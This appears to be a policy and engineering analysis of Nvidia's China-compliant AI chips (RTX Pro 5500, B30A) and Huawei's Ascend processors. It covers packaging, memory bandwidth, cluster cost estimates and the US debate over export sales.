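In September 2026 Nvidia quietly added the RTX Pro 5500 to its range of workstation cards. Nvidia probably designed it to meet the export limits, though it may be a general product that happens to meet them. Lilly (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* that the card has 84 GB of GDDR7, a power limit of 600 W and as many general-purpose cores as the RTX 5090. Nvidia's partner PNY lists a memory interface of 416 wires, which would require an odd mix of memory chips. Lilly suggests that this may be a misprint for 448, which fits the capacity better.

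At the RTX 5090's full AI speed, the card would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 6,700 and need a licence. If Nvidia sells it without one, the company must have limited its TPP to less than 4,800. Calling it a workstation card may also help, because a data-centre chip using the same die would have to stay below 2,400.

This time the Chinese government was more receptive. AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) cites a September report that the industry ministry had asked companies for their purchase plans, a sign that it might let some buy the card. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million cards at about $11,400 each, and that orders from all Chinese customers had passed 6 million. 정's *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (2026) puts the total at over 10 million by early December.

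Smaller companies also want Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500. Weimob, which provides online shops and marketing tools, plans to buy about 5,000 for a cluster that will generate images and short videos for merchants, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

Nvidia can't make nearly enough cards to fill the orders. One of Reuters' sources said it could produce at most 3 million worldwide in 2027, and another said buyers might get 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reports that Bloomberg's sources expected only tens of thousands of cards, or about 1 per cent of orders, in the next few months. The order totals probably overstate demand, because customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, but even a tenth of the total would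 be a million cards.

The RTX 6000D and the newer RTX Pro 5500 have the same memory bandwidth, and neither has NVLink. Demand rose mainly because buyers were short of computing power and no longer expected anything better, although the Pro 5500 may also be faster at arithmetic. The Pro 5500 costs $11,400, about as much as the H20 did, but has roughly a third of the H20's memory bandwidth.

### The B30A

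No published threshold explains the design of the B30A, which was far above the TPP thresholds and had nearly three times the memory bandwidth allowed in April 2025. Exporting it to China needed a political decision, which seemed possible for a while. On 11 August 2025, Trump said he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip and suggested that Nvidia could "take 30% to 50% off of it". Later that month, Reuters reported on the B30A, which had half the B300's performance.

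IFP puts the B30A's reported price at about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for a B300. Chinese technology companies privately called this a good deal, since two B30As would match the B300's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth for less money, excluding servers and networking. The B30A would also have had more than 12 times the H20's computing power for about twice the price. Nvidia planned to send samples to Chinese customers as early as September 2025.

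In November 2025 the White House reportedly told other agencies that it would not permit sales of the B30A, and BIS's January 2026 policy left the chip under a presumption of denial. Trump said during a visit to Shenzhen in November 2026 that he would allow Blackwell sales in "two or three years", once Nvidia had something newer, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). On 30 November, RIA Novosti's *Трамп заявил, что у Китая не должно быть доступа к передовым чипам* (2026) reported him as saying that China should not have access to advanced Blackwell chips. He presumably meant the data-centre models, because the RTX Pro 5500 is also a Blackwell.

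The Chinese government has therefore never had to decide whether to allow imports of the B30A. Its treatment of other Nvidia chips makes approval uncertain, though IFP argued that a long ban would be hard to sustain while Chinese manufacturers could not meet demand.

Nvidia did not have to modify the H200, which has half the B30A's TPP but more memory bandwidth. The US government licensed some H200 sales in 2026 because the chip was already a generation old, but it did not license the B30A, a halved version of a newer chip. Nvidia had stopped H200 shipments by November amid Chinese import restrictions.

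### A reported chip without HBM

A different kind of processor, the language processing unit (LPU), could combine a simple package with very high memory bandwidth. In August 2026, *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* (Liu, The Information) reported that Nvidia planned to begin small shipments of an LPU for Chinese customers by the end of the year. Liu cited two Nvidia employees and said several customers had already ordered it. The chip was based on technology that Nvidia had licensed from the US company Groq.

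Nvidia denied the report the same day. AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had no LPU sales in China and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap". This contradicts the report of a special version for China, but it doesn't rule out selling the ordinary LPU there later. Reuters had also reported in March that Nvidia was preparing a version for China. The product's existence is unproven, because the claim relies on unnamed sources and Nvidia flatly denies it.

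An LPU keeps the model's weights in static memory (SRAM) on the processor die instead of in HBM. The data never has to leave the die, so the chip doesn't need an interposer or nearby memory chips. Groq's first chip had about 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth, ten times as much as a B300, in a simple package with one die.

The drawback of SRAM is that it takes up far more room per bit than the DRAM in HBM, which limits how much a chip can hold. Groq's first chip held only 230 MB, so the 70 GB of weights in the earlier example would fill more than 300 chips. Each chip stores a small part of the model and passes its results to the next, which makes the links between chips essential. Nvidia pairs LPUs with ordinary GPUs. The Information said Nvidia had changed the software so that LPUs could work with processors available in China, because US rules kept its newest GPUs out of the country.

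The export limits probably ignore on-die memory. The January 2026 policy counts only DRAM bandwidth. Reports of the April 2025 letters don't define memory bandwidth as precisely, but nearly every AI processor has small on-die memories faster than 1,400 GB/s, and a limit that counted them would have blocked the RTX 6000D. The limits do count arithmetic speed. Groq's first chip could do 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 6,000, so even that older chip would need a licence unless Nvidia slowed it down. The reported limit of 1,100 GB/s on input and output could also be a problem for a design that depends on its links.

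### Cost, supply and existing designs

The export limits explain the RTX 6000D's low bandwidth but not its use of GDDR7, because Nvidia could have met the same limit with HBM. Two HBM3E stacks running at 5.4 Gb/s per wire, instead of the usual 8, would provide 2 × 1,024 × 5.4 ÷ 8 = 1,382 GB/s. That is almost the same bandwidth as the RTX 6000D's, but the card would have had at most 72 GB of memory, and Nvidia would have had to pay for an interposer and two expensive memory stacks. With bandwidth capped at that level, HBM would have saved some power but would mostly have been a waste of money.

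Speed also mattered. The US government imposed the limits in April, and by May Nvidia was reportedly weeks away from mass production. heise online concluded that Nvidia probably had no time to develop a new chip and would use the GB202, already in production for graphics cards. A die designed for China could have left out the 3D graphics circuits, making it smaller and cheaper. But another rule change could have made it unsellable, as happened to the A800 and H800 about a year after Nvidia introduced them. Tom's Hardware puts the write-down from the restrictions at $4.5 billion. A card that uses a common die is less risky because Nvidia can put unsold dies into other products.

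The B30A does not need CoWoS-L packaging because Nvidia halved the number of components. Its one Blackwell die and four HBM stacks cover about 1,300 mm² and fit easily on the largest CoWoS-S interposer, which is about 2,700 mm². Two dies and eight stacks cover almost 2,600 mm² before any gaps, which leaves hardly any room. Using CoWoS-L for the B30A would have added cost without making the chip faster.

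Nvidia had also considered this layout before anyone proposed it as a concession to China. In August 2024 SemiAnalysis reported plans for the B200A, a Blackwell chip with one die and four HBM stacks on CoWoS-S. Nvidia meant it for customers generally, at a time when CoWoS-L was in short supply. IFP points out that a half-size B300 would need no substantial redesign and that Nvidia could switch production between the two as demand and licences changed. It also mentions that Nvidia could instead have disabled some of the cores on a full-size chip, leaving the package unchanged.

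Limited supply gives Nvidia a reason to avoid CoWoS in chips for China, whatever the export rules measure. Every H20 uses an interposer and six HBM stacks that could go into a more profitable chip, and a B30A would use half of what a B300 needs. A GDDR7 card uses neither an interposer nor HBM, but it still needs a large die from TSMC and graphics memory, which DigiTimes expected to be scarce in 2025. The die now seems to be the bottleneck for the RTX Pro 5500. Two of Reuters' sources expect Nvidia to give much of its TSMC capacity to its Rubin chips from 2027, so Chinese buyers may wait a long time for the card even though it needs no advanced packaging.

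## Can buyers make up for weaker packaging with more chips?

Buyers can make up for most of the loss if fast links connect the extra chips. In the example below, two one-die chips joined by NVLink come within about 8 per cent of a two-die chip. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. Extra chips joined by an ordinary server connection still add memory bandwidth, but they can't process a single long prompt as fast as the two-die chip.

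### Four ways to split the work

Adding chips adds memory bandwidth because each chip reads its own part of the model while the others read theirs. Eight chips with 4 TB/s each can read at a combined 32 TB/s. But the chips also have to exchange intermediate results, and how much they exchange depends on how the developer divides the work.

Tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across the chips, speeds up the answer for a single user. But it needs fast links, because the chips usually have to combine their results twice per layer before any of them can continue.

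Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of successive layers, as in Nvidia's original plan for the Rubin CPX. Each chip passes on its results only once per token, at the end of its block, so slow links are enough. However, adding chips this way does not speed up one user's answer, because only one chip at a time works on a given token. The operator needs several batches in progress to keep all the chips busy.

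Expert parallelism suits sparse models. The developer puts different experts on different chips, and the system sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe the traffic this creates in a model from their company, DeepSeek. In each layer, a token goes to eight chosen experts and one that every token uses. The system sends each expert about 7,000 values at 1 byte each and gets back the same number at 2 bytes each, so each token creates about 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes = 189 kB of traffic per layer.

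Data parallelism gives each chip or group of chips a complete copy of the model and different text to work on. The copies need to communicate only during training.

| Method | What each chip holds | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | 2.6 MB per token each way (Llama 3.1 70B on two chips) |
| Pipeline | A block of layers | 16 kB per token between neighbouring blocks (same model) |
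| Expert | Some of the experts | About 11.5 MB per token (DeepSeek V3) |
| Data | A complete copy | None when answering users; corrections to all the weights after each training step |

Large systems combine these methods. They usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where the links are fastest, and use the others between servers.

### How many one-die chips match a two-die chip?

The eight-stack package from the earlier comparison has two dies, 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 192 GB of memory. Two of the four-stack, one-die packages have the same totals. Suppose these two packages use tensor parallelism to run a 70-billion-parameter model built like Llama 3.1 70B, with 8-bit weights.

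The model has 80 layers, so the chips exchange results 160 times for each new token. Each exchange carries 8,192 values of 2 bytes, or 16 kB. There is also a fixed delay, which Zhao and colleagues measured at 3.33 microseconds for a tiny message over NVLink. For one user, with 450 GB/s each way, a token takes:

- reading half the weights on each chip: 35 GB ÷ 4 TB/s = 8.75 ms
- fixed delays: 160 × 3.33 µs = 0.53 ms
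- sending the data: 160 × 16 kB ÷ 450 GB/s = 0.006 ms

The total is 9.29 ms per token, or 108 tokens per second, compared with 114 for the two-die chip. Link speed hardly matters here because the messages are so small.

The speed of the link between chips matters much more for a long prompt. For a 10,000-token prompt, each chip sends 26.2 GB in total. The arithmetic takes 0.70 seconds on two dies. Sending the data adds 0.06 seconds over NVLink and 0.41 seconds over a 16-lane PCI Express 5.0 connection, which carries 64 GB/s each way.

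| | One two-die chip | Two one-die chips, NVLink | Two one-die chips, PCI Express 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt | 0.70 s | 0.76 s | 1.11 s |
| Answering one user (tokens per second) | 114 | 108 | 107 |
| Answering 93 users with 8,000 tokens of context each (total tokens per second) | 3,900 | 3,700 | 3,300 |

These figures assume that the chips never calculate and exchange data at the same time, which is pessimistic. They also assume the same fixed delay on both links, which probably makes PCI Express look faster than it is.

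With NVLink, a buyer needs about 2.1 to 2.2 one-die chips for each two-die chip. With PCI Express, 2.4 are enough to match the total output for the 93 users. But no number of one-die chips connected by PCI Express can match the two-die chip's time on a single prompt if they use tensor parallelism in this way. With *n* chips, each must send 2 × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n* × 26.2 GB. This approaches 52.4 GB as *n* grows, which takes 0.82 seconds to send, longer than the two-die chip's total time on the prompt.

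A buyer with slow links can instead put a full copy of the model on each chip and give each chip different prompts. Two chips then process as many prompts as the two-die chip, though each user waits 1.4 seconds instead of 0.7. But storing the weights twice leaves less room for users' contexts, so the two chips together would generate about 1,660 tokens per second, less than half the two-die chip's 3,900.

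Cards with GDDR7 are a more expensive way to match a large package's memory bandwidth. Six RTX Pro 5500s provide 8.4 TB/s, slightly more than a B300. At the reported price they would cost about $68,000, compared with $53,000 for the B300, and they could draw up to 3.6 kW. If Nvidia keeps each card's TPP below 4,800, the six together would have less than half the B300's peak arithmetic speed. The cards also lack NVLink.

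### The estimate for a B30A cluster

IFP compared clusters with equal peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, so the B30A cluster has twice as many chips. It divided the cost of a B300 cluster into 71 per cent for servers, 19 per cent for the network between servers and 10 per cent for energy, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. It then estimated how each part would change:

- Servers would cost 1.1 times as much. IFP put an eight-chip B300 server at $530,000 and an eight-chip B30A server at $293,000, and the buyer needs two of the latter.
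- The network would cost twice as much, because its cost grows with the number of chips.
- Energy would cost 0.8 times as much. IFP assumed that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server.

The total is 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24. The figure is therefore 24 per cent in IFP's appendix, compared with "about 20%" in its summary. The appendix describes the numbers as high-level estimates.

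The server prices look reasonable. IFP had no prices for either server, so it multiplied the price of one chip by 10 for the B300 and 13 for the B30A, the ratios it had found for H200 and H20 servers. Subtracting the price of the eight chips leaves about $106,000 for the other parts of the B300 server and $113,000 for those of the B30A server, and these parts should cost about the same in both. But the result depends on a reported B30A price of $22,500, which is less than half the price of a B300. At exactly half, the cluster would cost 33 per cent more.

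The energy assumption is weaker. The factor of 2.4 comes from comparing an H200 server (10.2 kW) with an H20 server (4.2 kW), but Nvidia made the H20 by cutting most of the chip's arithmetic speed. A B30A would do half the work of a B300 and should use roughly half the power. Two B30A servers would probably draw more than one B300 server because they need two sets of fans and other parts. Energy is only a tenth of the cost, so raising its factor from 0.8 to 1.1 adds just 3 percentage points.

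IFP may have overestimated the network cost for large clusters. Doubling the network also doubles its total bandwidth, so a buyer could give each B30A a connection half as fast and still have as much bandwidth as the B300 cluster. If that kept the network cost the same, the B30A cluster would cost only 5 per cent more. For smaller clusters, the extra chips can require three layers of switches instead of two. Zhao and colleagues put the cost per connection at $4,390 with two layers and $7,500 with three. With the third layer, the B30A cluster would cost about 35 per cent more.

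IFP also assumed that both clusters would use the same share of their peak speed, because the two chips have the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. This doesn't account for how much computing power NVLink connects in each server. Eight B30As are half as powerful as eight B300s, so a model that fits in one B300 server may need two B30A servers, with more data sent over the slower network between them. If this lowered the B30As' utilisation by a tenth, the extra cost would rise to 38 per cent.

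| Assumption | Extra cost of the B30A cluster |
|---|---|
| IFP's figures | 24% |
| Network costs the same for both clusters | 5% |
| Two B30A servers use 1.1 times the energy of one B300 server | 27% |
| B30A costs exactly half as much as a B300 | 33% |
| Extra chips require a third layer of switches | 35% |
| B30As achieve a tenth less of their peak speed | 38% |

IFP's main conclusion holds up even if several of these are true. Halving the package makes a cluster somewhat more expensive, but nowhere near twice as expensive, if Nvidia also halves the price and keeps NVLink. Nobody has been able to check the estimate on a real cluster because the B30A never went on sale.

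### DeepSeek's training run on H800s

The best-documented case of a Chinese developer working around a chip limit is DeepSeek's training of its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same package and memory as the H100 but slower NVLink, so DeepSeek had to work around limited links between chips, not simpler packaging.

Zhao and colleagues reported 200 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction, of which they could use about 160. Each chip also had its own InfiniBand adapter for traffic between servers, which was rated at 50 GB/s and delivered about 40. DeepSeek changed its software and the model itself to fit these limits.

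First, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it divided the layers into a 16-stage pipeline and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. It also used a form of data parallelism that splits the running record of past corrections among the chips instead of storing a full copy on each. A scheduling method called DualPipe let the chips calculate for one batch while they exchanged data for another.

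DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. V3 has 256 experts to choose from in each layer, with 32 on each server. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, and the system would have to send eight copies over InfiniBand. The limit halves that worst case to four copies, one per server, and NVLink then passes each copy to the right chips inside. In exchange, the model loses some freedom in choosing its experts.

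The chips sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit form, half the size of the usual 16-bit values. The team also designed a more compact number format for sending the results back but did not use it, because the conversion could have made communication take 50 to 100 per cent longer.

With these changes, the cluster processed about 273 billion tokens per day. It achieved 43.7 per cent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, or 38.9 per cent under a stricter count of the model's operations. Those percentages somewhat overstate the cluster's efficiency because the chips did some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. The chips spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step waiting for other stages of the pipeline. DeepSeek also had to use up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to manage communication. It did not train the same model on H100s, so there is no direct measurement of how much the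 slower links lengthened training.

Links also limit how fast such a model can answer. Zhao and colleagues calculated a ceiling for a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time:

- Data per layer: 32 × 189 kB = 6.05 MB
- Time to send it at 50 GB/s: 121 µs
- Time for all 61 layers, with two batches taking turns: 2 × 61 × 121 µs = 14.8 ms, or 67 tokens per second for each user

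The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second at 900 GB/s each way, as in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. Both figures are theoretical. On the same assumptions, chips that could communicate only over PCI Express 5.0 would reach about 87 tokens per second, however fast their memory was.

Some of DeepSeek's other methods would help more directly with the slow or small memory that simpler packaging can cause. V3 compresses its stored context to 70 kB per token, compared with 516 kB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It can also predict an extra token ahead and check it in the next step. These predictions were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which made generation 1.8 times as fast. Both methods also work on unrestricted chips, so they don't close the gap between buyers.

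Software had made the H800 workable, but Zhao and colleagues still wanted hardware with more bandwidth. They asked for a single network to replace the separate systems inside and between servers, and for dedicated circuits to handle communication, which would free the processor cores for calculation. They also wanted hardware that compresses data before sending it and prioritizes urgent traffic. Three of their requests involve more advanced packaging: network adapters inside the processor's package, memory stacked directly on the processor, and systems built on a whole wafer.

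### How Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies

Huawei's chips are the closest thing to a natural experiment on packaging. The Ascend 910C, its main AI processor in 2025, has the same basic layout as Nvidia's B200, with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, but the connection between its dies is far slower. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the specifications.

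| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2 | 2 |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 8 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (operations per second) | 752 trillion | About 2,500 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Die-to-die bandwidth, each way | 0.27 TB/s | 5 TB/s |

Nvidia's link between dies is more than 18 times as fast as Huawei's. This is partly because Nvidia's dies have faster memory to share, but Huawei's link is also slow relative to its own chip's memory. If software spread its data evenly over all eight memory stacks, each 910C die would need 0.8 TB/s from its neighbour, three times what the link can carry. The package's usable memory bandwidth would then fall from 3.2 to about 1.1 TB/s.

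Huawei's software therefore treats the two dies in a package as separate processors. To run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on V3, Zuo and colleagues used 160 packages for decode and divided the experts among their 320 dies. Each die can send 196 GB/s to the outside network, nearly three-quarters of what it can send to the die beside it. Putting two dies in one package saves space and parts, but it gives the software little that a good network couldn't provide.

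The package is probably not the main reason the link is slow. An ordinary substrate that met the UCIe targets could carry about 2.8 TB/s each way along 25 mm of die edge, ten times as much as Huawei's link. Huawei used the same die in the single-die 910B, so the die may not have enough circuits for a faster connection.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei made up for slower chips by connecting many more of them. CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the system usually compared with it, connects 72 packages in one rack with copper cables. Copper can't carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so Huawei used 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but dropped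 it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

The Huawei system has about 1.7 times the peak 16-bit arithmetic speed of the NVL72, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory capacity. But it needs more than five times as many packages and about four times the power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the power as 559 kW for Huawei's system and 145 kW for Nvidia's. For the same amount of arithmetic, Huawei's system uses 2.3 to 2.5 times as much power, depending on the estimate. Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that this is a reasonable trade because China has plenty of electricity and is short of chips.

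Zuo and colleagues report that their network moves data between servers less than 3 per cent slower than within one, and adds less than a microsecond of delay. In their tests, calculating and communicating at the same time raised decode output by only 6 to 9 per cent. The team behind SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, had reported a 35 per cent gain from the same technique on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute their smaller gain to their faster network, which leaves less waiting time for the technique to remove.

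They also compared their results for DeepSeek-R1 with published results for Nvidia chips:

| System | Prompt tokens per second, per chip | Answer tokens per second, per chip | Time per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 | About 50 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 2,325 | About 50 ms |
| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | About 56 ms |

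A 910C with two dies and eight older memory stacks thus does about as much decoding as an H800 with one die and five stacks, which fits their memory bandwidths of 3.2 and 3.35 TB/s. The comparison isn't exact, because Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow ran only their own tests, with 96 users per chip, while the H800 and H100 tests had 128. Demand on the live service was also uneven.

Each 910C produced less when users needed faster answers. At 15 ms per token, it could serve only eight users and produced 538 tokens per second, 72 per cent less than at 49 ms. Buyers can restore the total by adding chips, but each user then costs more to serve.

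These results are for running a finished model, and the evidence on training is less favourable. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. IFP blames unreliable software, a problem that gets worse in large clusters, and says that Chinese companies trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips. These problems have little to do with packaging.

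### Huawei's chips and memory in 2026

In 2026 Huawei began selling the Ascend 950 in two versions, with the same processor core but different memory. The 950PR, the version for prefill, uses cheaper memory that Huawei calls HiBL 1.0. Huawei had planned 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, but TrendForce reports that the card went on sale with 112 GB and 1.4 TB/s. That bandwidth is less than half that of the older 910C and almost the same as that of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500. US export limits don't apply to Huawei's own products, but it still chose slow memory for prefill, for much the same reason Nvidia did with the original Rubin CPX.

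The 950DT is for decode and training. Its memory, HiZQ 2.0, is Huawei's own type of HBM and provides 144 GB at 4 TB/s, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). This is the same bandwidth planned for the B30A. Peddie, in *Huawei’s Ascend 950 AI processor*, gives 2 TB/s for the 950DT's links to other chips. The comparable figure for the 910C is about 0.8 TB/s, if both figures count both directions.

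Huawei may also have stopped joining two processor dies. Convequity's investor analysis *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap* says the 950PR's processor "seems to be monolithic", meaning a single die. If so, Huawei avoided the slow link between dies instead of improving it. A teardown would be better evidence.

The systems are growing too. Peddie describes a design that connects up to 8,192 chips. The version Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips and 256 TB of memory, according to Jin's *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (2026). That is about 250 GB per chip, so the total probably includes memory outside the Ascend packages. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave the service's launch dates as 30 September in China and 30 November worldwide. In November, a data centre in southern China for foreign customers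 became the first to run a cluster of 950DTs, at a cost of about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

On 3 December the Chinese company MiniMax released M4, a sparse model that uses 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion parameters per token. On the 950DT, it generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip and gives each user 100 tokens per second, so each chip serves about 16 users. *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) reports that this is three times the output of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1, on Nvidia's GB300. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports only that M4 matches rival models on the GB300.

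Either result would be impressive, since the 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and 13 per cent of its arithmetic speed. But the tests used different models on the two chips, so the results reflect M4's design more than the hardware. For example, M4 moves stored context to solid-state drives to save HBM. Running M4 on both chips would be a fairer test, and the GB300 would probably do better because it has twice the memory bandwidth.

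Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, should narrow the memory gap. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) reports that it is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, more bandwidth than a B300 has.

### Packaging, manufacturing process or memory supply?

Packaging explains little of the difference between the 910C and the B200, because both packages hold two dies and eight HBM stacks. The 910C has less than a third of the B200's arithmetic speed because its dies use an older design and an older, 7-nanometre process. Its memory bandwidth is lower because each stack provides 400 GB/s instead of 1,000. The older process also accounts for much of CloudMatrix's power use, though the optical network adds to it.

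Of the weaknesses in the chips Huawei used for CloudMatrix, only the slow bandwidth between dies looks like a packaging problem. Huawei handled it by treating each die as a separate processor and building a fast network. This supports the idea that buyers can replace a large package with several smaller ones. It doesn't show what that would cost with Nvidia's chips, because Huawei also had to make up for slower dies and memory.

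Manufacturing problems affect both the number and speed of the chips Huawei can make. A teardown reported by Notebookcheck found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in a 910C. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. They expected the Chinese foundry SMIC to make enough dies to replace TSMC's by the end of 2025, even though many of SMIC's were defective. TrendForce cites a Chinese report that the 950DT probably uses SMIC's newer N+3 process.

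HBM was the tighter limit. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues counted 13 million foreign HBM stacks in China, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and expected the stacks to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM. They considered GDDR a poor substitute for HBM for leading language models because it is too slow for reinforcement learning and large-scale inference.

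Suppliers even used packaging to get around the HBM controls. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie, they shipped HBM to China in packages with a cheap logic die, apparently attached with solder weak enough for buyers to remove the memory and reuse it. By September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believed that SemiAnalysis had stopped this by exposing it.

Their forecast may have been too low, because it came ten days before Huawei announced its own HBM (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*). The 950DT's launch shows that Huawei can now get HBM with competitive bandwidth, but not how much it can get. If HBM is still scarce, Huawei can't make up for weaker chips by adding more of them, because every extra 950DT needs HBM too. Chinese buyers of Nvidia's GDDR7 cards don't depend on HBM supply, but those cards are much harder to combine because they lack NVLink.

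## Should the United States sell chips limited in this way?

If the United States wants to keep a large lead in AI computing power, it should not sell the B30A in volume, because buyers can combine its halved packages at little extra cost. Cards with graphics memory, such as the RTX Pro 5500, each add much less computing power, so the risk depends on how many Nvidia sells. Three million of them, the most Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027, would have about the same total arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as all the chips the US government licensed for China between December 2025 and May 2026.

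Supporters of sales put more weight on Nvidia's revenue and on keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Chinese government weakened their case in 2026 by keeping out most of the licensed chips.

### The case for selling

The simplest argument for selling these chips is revenue. IFP puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue at 26 per cent before the controls began in 2022. The US government also collects a 25 per cent tariff on H200s that enter the United States on their way to China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A tariff on the full sale price would come to about $600 million. Those sales were small for Nvidia. Analysts had expected revenue of $206.6 billion in its previous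 financial year, and $2.4 billion is less than 5 per cent of the quarterly average.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Moving code from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's chips takes work, so a developer who starts on Nvidia hardware tends to stay. Supporters of the sales also argue that every Nvidia sale takes a customer from Huawei, leaving it with less money and experience to put into its next chip.

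President Trump's approach was to allow exports while keeping a gap in performance. In August 2025 he said no other country would have Nvidia's best Blackwell chips for five years, but that he might approve a Blackwell "enhanced" in "a negative way". He suggested a cut of 30 to 50 per cent, which would leave a B300 with a TPP of 30,000 to 42,000, so the full chip would be only 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the reduced one. The H200, which he approved that December, has about a quarter of the B300's TPP, a much wider gap. Nvidia called the H200 decision "a thoughtful balance". BIS's January 2026 policy then added conditions to protect American buyers.

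Some supporters also object to Congress setting the limits. Former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) argues in his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that chip controls should stay out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the US chip industry.

### The case against selling

IFP, which favours tight controls, makes the most detailed case against the B30A. It mainly argues that a gap between single chips does not carry over to clusters, so buyers of B30As would get top American technology "just in different packaging". Trump's 50 per cent cut would have raised the cost of a Chinese cluster by only about a quarter.

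Opponents also worry about military use. The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says that advanced computing enables "novel military capabilities". In 2026 the government approved sales to four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, which together make up 31 per cent of all the chips approved.

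Being on the list is weak evidence that the armed forces would use these chips, since most of Tencent's and Alibaba's business is civilian. Some approved buyers were also added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN in July 2025 that China's military would not build on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. That may be true of weapons, but it is less convincing for research or intelligence work, where a military customer could rent time in a commercial data centre and would lose little if the supply later stopped.

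### From a 31-fold lead to under fourfold

IFP's best-known argument is about the US lead over China in AI computing power. In October 2025 it estimated how much computing power each country would add in 2026, measured in B300-equivalents (a chip's TPP divided by the B300's). It assumed that US companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, including 4.34 million from Nvidia, and that Chinese companies would produce 167,000. It also assumed that US customers would get three-quarters of whatever did not go to China and that customers in partner countries would get the rest.

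- Exports banned, no smuggling: 0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000 = 31
- China buys B30As equal to 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output: 0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ (1.13 million + 167,000) = 4.0

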